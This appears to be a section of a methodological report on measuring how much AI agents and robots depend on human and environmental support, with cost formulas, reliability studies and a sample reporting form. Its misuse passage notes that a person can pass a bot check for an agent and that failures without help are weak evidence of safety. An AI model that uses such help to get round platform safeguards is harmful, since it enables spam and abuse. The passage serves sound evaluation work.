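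*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and risky uses require caution. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video of people working, because it lacks the information about touch that skilled hands depend on.

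Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI would quickly solve the problems of physical work. Rapid progress in software makes the faster forecasts harder to dismiss, but a system that can write a repair plan for a substation may still be unable to replace its transformer. A data centre where robots replaced failed parts for several years, with every technician's visit counted, would provide more direct evidence, though the count would leave out the people who made the spare parts.

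## Decide whether the dependence matters and report it

Once a test has found a dependence, someone has to decide whether it matters. There are several reasonable arguments that it often doesn't. For example, a data centre depends on the people who make its spare parts, and that doesn't necessarily make it worse.

### People depend on others too

A surgeon needs electricity, sterile instruments and an anaesthetist to operate, and nobody concludes from this that the surgeon lacks skill. So it may seem unfair to mark down an AI system for needing a power supply or a technician.

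A fair test doesn't stop at finding the dependence. It also checks whether the claim includes the support, whether someone has worked out what the support costs, and whether it is likely to be present where the system will be used. A surgeon's needs usually pass all three checks, because hospitals list them, budget for them and keep a generator for power cuts. The good lighting that the Thai eye-screening model needed didn't pass all three, because the abstract of the 2019 study didn't mention it and some clinics didn't have it.

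When a buyer compares an AI agent with a person, the support that both need largely cancels out. For example, an office pays for electricity whether a clerk or an agent writes the monthly report. The comparison should include any support that only one of them needs, such as a desk for the clerk or someone to rename the files every month for the agent.

### Changing the environment to suit the machine

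Simplifying a machine's surroundings is often cheaper than making the machine more capable. The economist David Autor called this "environmental control" in 2014. He pointed out that car factories use robots to install windscreens, but repair companies send technicians, because replacing a broken windscreen takes more adaptability than the robots had.

Autor's main example was a warehouse system made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Software directs wheeled robots that carry whole shelves across a level floor. People put the goods on the shelves, and other people take them off, guided by a laser pointer. The robots never touch the goods, so people do all the work that needs dexterity.

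The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the same practice "enveloping". In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher is a waterproof box built around a simple mechanism, which is much easier to make than a humanoid that washes plates at the sink. Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, the skill it takes, from its complexity, the computing steps and memory it takes. Enveloping makes a task less difficult but often more complex, and machines handle complexity well. He also says that more capable machines need less enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his later work, presents the same argument with the same example.

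Adapting the environment to the machine, as Autor and Floridi describe, is good engineering, even if a withdrawal test shows that the machine depends on it. The dishwasher's price includes its box, and no manufacturer claims that the machine will clear the table. The warehouse is a harder case because its envelope includes people. The robots bring the shelves to human pickers, so it would be inaccurate to claim that robots run the warehouse. Measuring the support gap can also strengthen the case for an envelope. If marking the shelves raises a robot's success rate by 20 points and better software raises it by 5 for the same money, the engineer should mark the shelves.

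Software agents also work only under certain conditions. In the experiments in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans when it had a weak scaffold (the instructions and procedures around it) but produced valid data policies when it had a strong one. The paper recommends reporting results at several levels of support, from an open instruction through a list of skills to a fully scripted pipeline. Success at the lowest level shows that the agent can discover a method, while success near the highest shows that it can carry one out.

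### Controlled conditions and comparable results

If every tester used a different messy environment, nobody could compare two systems. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, still recommend long, realistic tasks in which people may help the agent past incidental obstacles, though they acknowledge that such tests can't cleanly rank models. With only a few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

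Controlled tests are worth keeping, as long as testers limit their claims to the conditions they tested. For example, a high MLE-bench score supports a claim about tasks that come with clean data. A withdrawal test is also a controlled experiment, so testers don't have to choose between control and realism.

Control also helps only if the report describes it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to reconcile two published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. They came from different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite.

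### Whether better models will close the gap

Agents have improved quickly, even at whole freelance projects, so a support gap measured this year may be much smaller next year. The published evidence is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. It also injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded instructions.

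Robustness was measured as the success rate under each disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, so these disturbances no longer lowered success rates much. Rewording still lowered many models' success rates. Overall reliability, which also covers consistency between runs and the accuracy of a model's confidence, had improved only slightly in two years.

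The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes an agent meets in practice. On Yin and colleagues' altered websites, recent agents still lost about 23 points on average. Those changes may have been harder because an agent had to notice them and work around them.

For any particular support, repeated measurements would show whether the gap is closing. The tester gives each new model the same withdrawal test, with the same tasks and harness. Invented results for three successive models might look like this:

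| | Success with support | Success without support | Support gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 40% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 63% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 89% |

The gap is 30 points for both model 1 and model 2, but success without the support more than doubles, and the gap alone would not show that progress. A small change in the gap could also be chance. In the earlier example with 200 tasks, the 18-point gap had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the errors of two such gaps are independent, the margin for the difference between them is about 9 points, so a fall from 18 to 12 points is within the margin.

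Repeated tests should use saved copies of websites and data where possible. Some steps will still need a person however good the models become. For example, Apple requires a person to start an app's public release.

### What to decide for each purpose

The same dependence can rule out a purchase, hardly affect a forecast and offer no protection against misuse.

| Purpose | What to measure | When the dependence matters |
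|---|---|---|
| Buying a system | Cost per accepted result, including support | The total exceeds the cost of the alternative, or the buyer can't provide the support |
| Forecasting automation | Hours of support at two or more levels of output | Support grows about as fast as output |
| Assessing misuse | Success with all the help a plausible user could give | The missing support is scarce and someone controls it |
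| Assessing accidents | What the system does when support fails | It fails silently or stops in a dangerous place |

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how the first three differ. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw harness, a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts, and told it to publish a simple iPhone app. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

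The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Preparation took about eight hours of people's time and $50 of model processing. People intervened five times during the run, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth intervention was avoidable, since the agent already had the login details but had lost track of them.

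**Buying.** A buyer can calculate the cost of a usable result as

cost per accepted result = set-up cost / accepted results + (running cost + support + checking, per attempt) / success rate

At a hypothetical $60 an hour, the eight hours of work bring the set-up cost to $530. That is a lot for one app, but less than $11 per app if spread over 50. The researchers think changes to the harness could cut the total cost of a run by a factor of ten. The buyer would still have to pay for repairs, because the published app had a sound switch that did nothing. One run also isn't enough to estimate the success rate.

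The cost of human help can make the system with the lower advertised price more expensive to use. Suppose system A is advertised at $2 per attempt, needs $6 of human help per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. System B is advertised at $5, needs $1 of help and succeeds 80% of the time. Excluding set-up costs, each accepted result costs an average of $8.89 with A and $7.50 with B.

**Forecasting.** Kapoor and colleagues note that later apps can share the same set-up. A person must still approve each release, so some of the work recurs. If set-up takes 8 hours and each app then takes 15 minutes of a person's time (again an invented figure), 10 apps need 10.5 hours and 1,000 apps need 258. A hundredfold increase in output therefore needs about 25 times as much support. The time per app falls towards 15 minutes but can't go below it unless the recurring work shrinks. Forecasters need the recurring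 time reported separately, not just a total for one run, and should check whether it falls with each new model.

**Assessing misuse.** The five interventions should do little to reassure an app-store operator worried about spam, because a spammer would gladly spend eight hours on set-up and click to approve each release. For this reason, the researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them. More generally, an agent's failure without support is weak evidence of safety, because a user can supply what the agent can't obtain. For example, an agent stopped by a bot check may be able to do everything after it, and a person can pass the check in seconds.

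The assessor should therefore test the agent with all the help a plausible user could provide. If the agent fails only because it lacks something scarce, such as a licensed material, its failure is somewhat better evidence of safety. But that safety depends on whoever controls the material, so the assessor has to examine that control too.

Reports should also state the limits on an agent's time and computing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, includes prompting, tools and scaffolding in its minimum requirements but asks for resource limits only for full compliance. When an evaluation is used to judge misuse, reporting those limits should be a minimum requirement, because an agent that fails within an hour might succeed in a week.

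When assessing accidents, the main evidence is a system's failures without support, as San Francisco's blackout showed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for systems that act without human review. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

### A one-page reporting form

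The form below describes an invented laboratory that mixes paint to match requested colours, sprays test panels and measures the result. Its maker advertises that it "runs autonomously for 17 days". A-Lab's first campaign lasted the same time, and people also refilled supplies during it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 17 days, the laboratory matched 340 of 400 requested colours (85%) |
| Supports present | Measurements of each requested colour, filtered pigments, daily refilling and cleaning, a technician on call for faults, power, network |
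| Supports withdrawn | (a) Colour measurements, replaced by a painted sample that the laboratory had to measure itself; (b) the technician's help with faults |
| Support gaps, with 95% intervals | (a) 86% − 71% = 15 points (6 to 24), same 100 colours; (b) 85% − 55% = 30 points (12 to 48), six pairs of days |
| Interventions | 34, taking 17 hours in total: 17 refills, 11 blocked nozzles, 6 restarts. Longest time without one: 23 hours |
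| Excluded runs | None. Excluding 42 requests that blocked nozzles spoiled would raise the rate to 95% |
| Silent failures | 12 of the 352 matches that the laboratory reported were wrong, according to a separate colour meter |
| Conditions not tested | No daily refill; a power cut; pigments from another supplier; (a) and (b) together; one technician for several laboratories |

The interval for (a) is calculated from the colours whose result changed. Without the measurements, the laboratory lost 19 matches and gained 4, so the formula for paired tests gives a margin of about 9 points.

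For (b), each day counts as one observation, like each run of a robot without resets. The tester ran 20 colours on each of six days with the technician and repeated them on six days without the technician. The success rate fell by 10, 55, 25, 40, 15 and 35 points, an average of 30. The standard deviation of these differences is 16.7 points and the multiplier for six pairs is 2.57, so the margin is 2.57 × 16.7 / √6 ≈ 18 points.

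Treating the 120 colours in each condition as independent would give a margin of only 11 points. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rely on implicit assumptions and quantify uncertainty inaccurately.

The advertised claim is wrong even by the maker's own log, since the laboratory never went a full day without help. The form supports this version instead:

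> Over 17 days, the laboratory matched 85% of requested colours, and people intervened 34 times for a total of 17 hours. It never ran for more than 23 hours without help. In separate tests, its success rate was 55% on days when nobody fixed its faults and 85% on days when a technician did.

Even a headline can mention the human help, as in "Laboratory matches 85% of paint colours over 17 days with daily human help". This is less exciting than omitting the help, but it is accurate, and a paint company could use it to plan staff rotas.

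### How the form compares with existing proposals

The closest existing proposal is the minimum reporting standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Its six items include the harness, reset conditions, network access, credentials, how often people intervened, and which outcomes were verified externally. It also covers the exact model, costs and archived logs, which a tester should attach to the one-page form. The standard requires testers to report which support was present but not to run the system without it, so readers can't tell how much each kind of support contributed.

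Other proposals also record human help without measuring its effect. Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting when, why and how people step in. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. They found that 88% of the reports stated where people took part, 67% disclosed how many attempts the researchers made and how they selected the result, and only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to check a run. Listing where people took part is a good start, but it doesn't distinguish a technician who presses one button from one who works all night.

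Benchmark checklists mainly address whether a score is valid within its environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents one that covers task validity, scoring validity, and reporting. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark, where each task runs in software that people prepared and verified. This preparation is evidence of a valid task under the checklist, but it is also a support in the inventory. A benchmark can therefore meet the checklist and still have a large support gap.

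Disclosure is poor even for details that can be reported without withdrawal tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they identified the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. The MLE-bench paper gives token counts, so the audit is wrong to report that none of the eight disclosed inference cost. The auditor had worked from the abstract and the code repository because a web version of the paper failed to load. Correcting the error would raise the average by at most 0.025.

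Official guidance is still developing. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from its best-practice document because reliability, scaffolding and sandbox configuration need more specific methods. A tester who already follows one of these proposals can keep it and add the form's rows on withdrawn supports, support gaps and conditions not tested.
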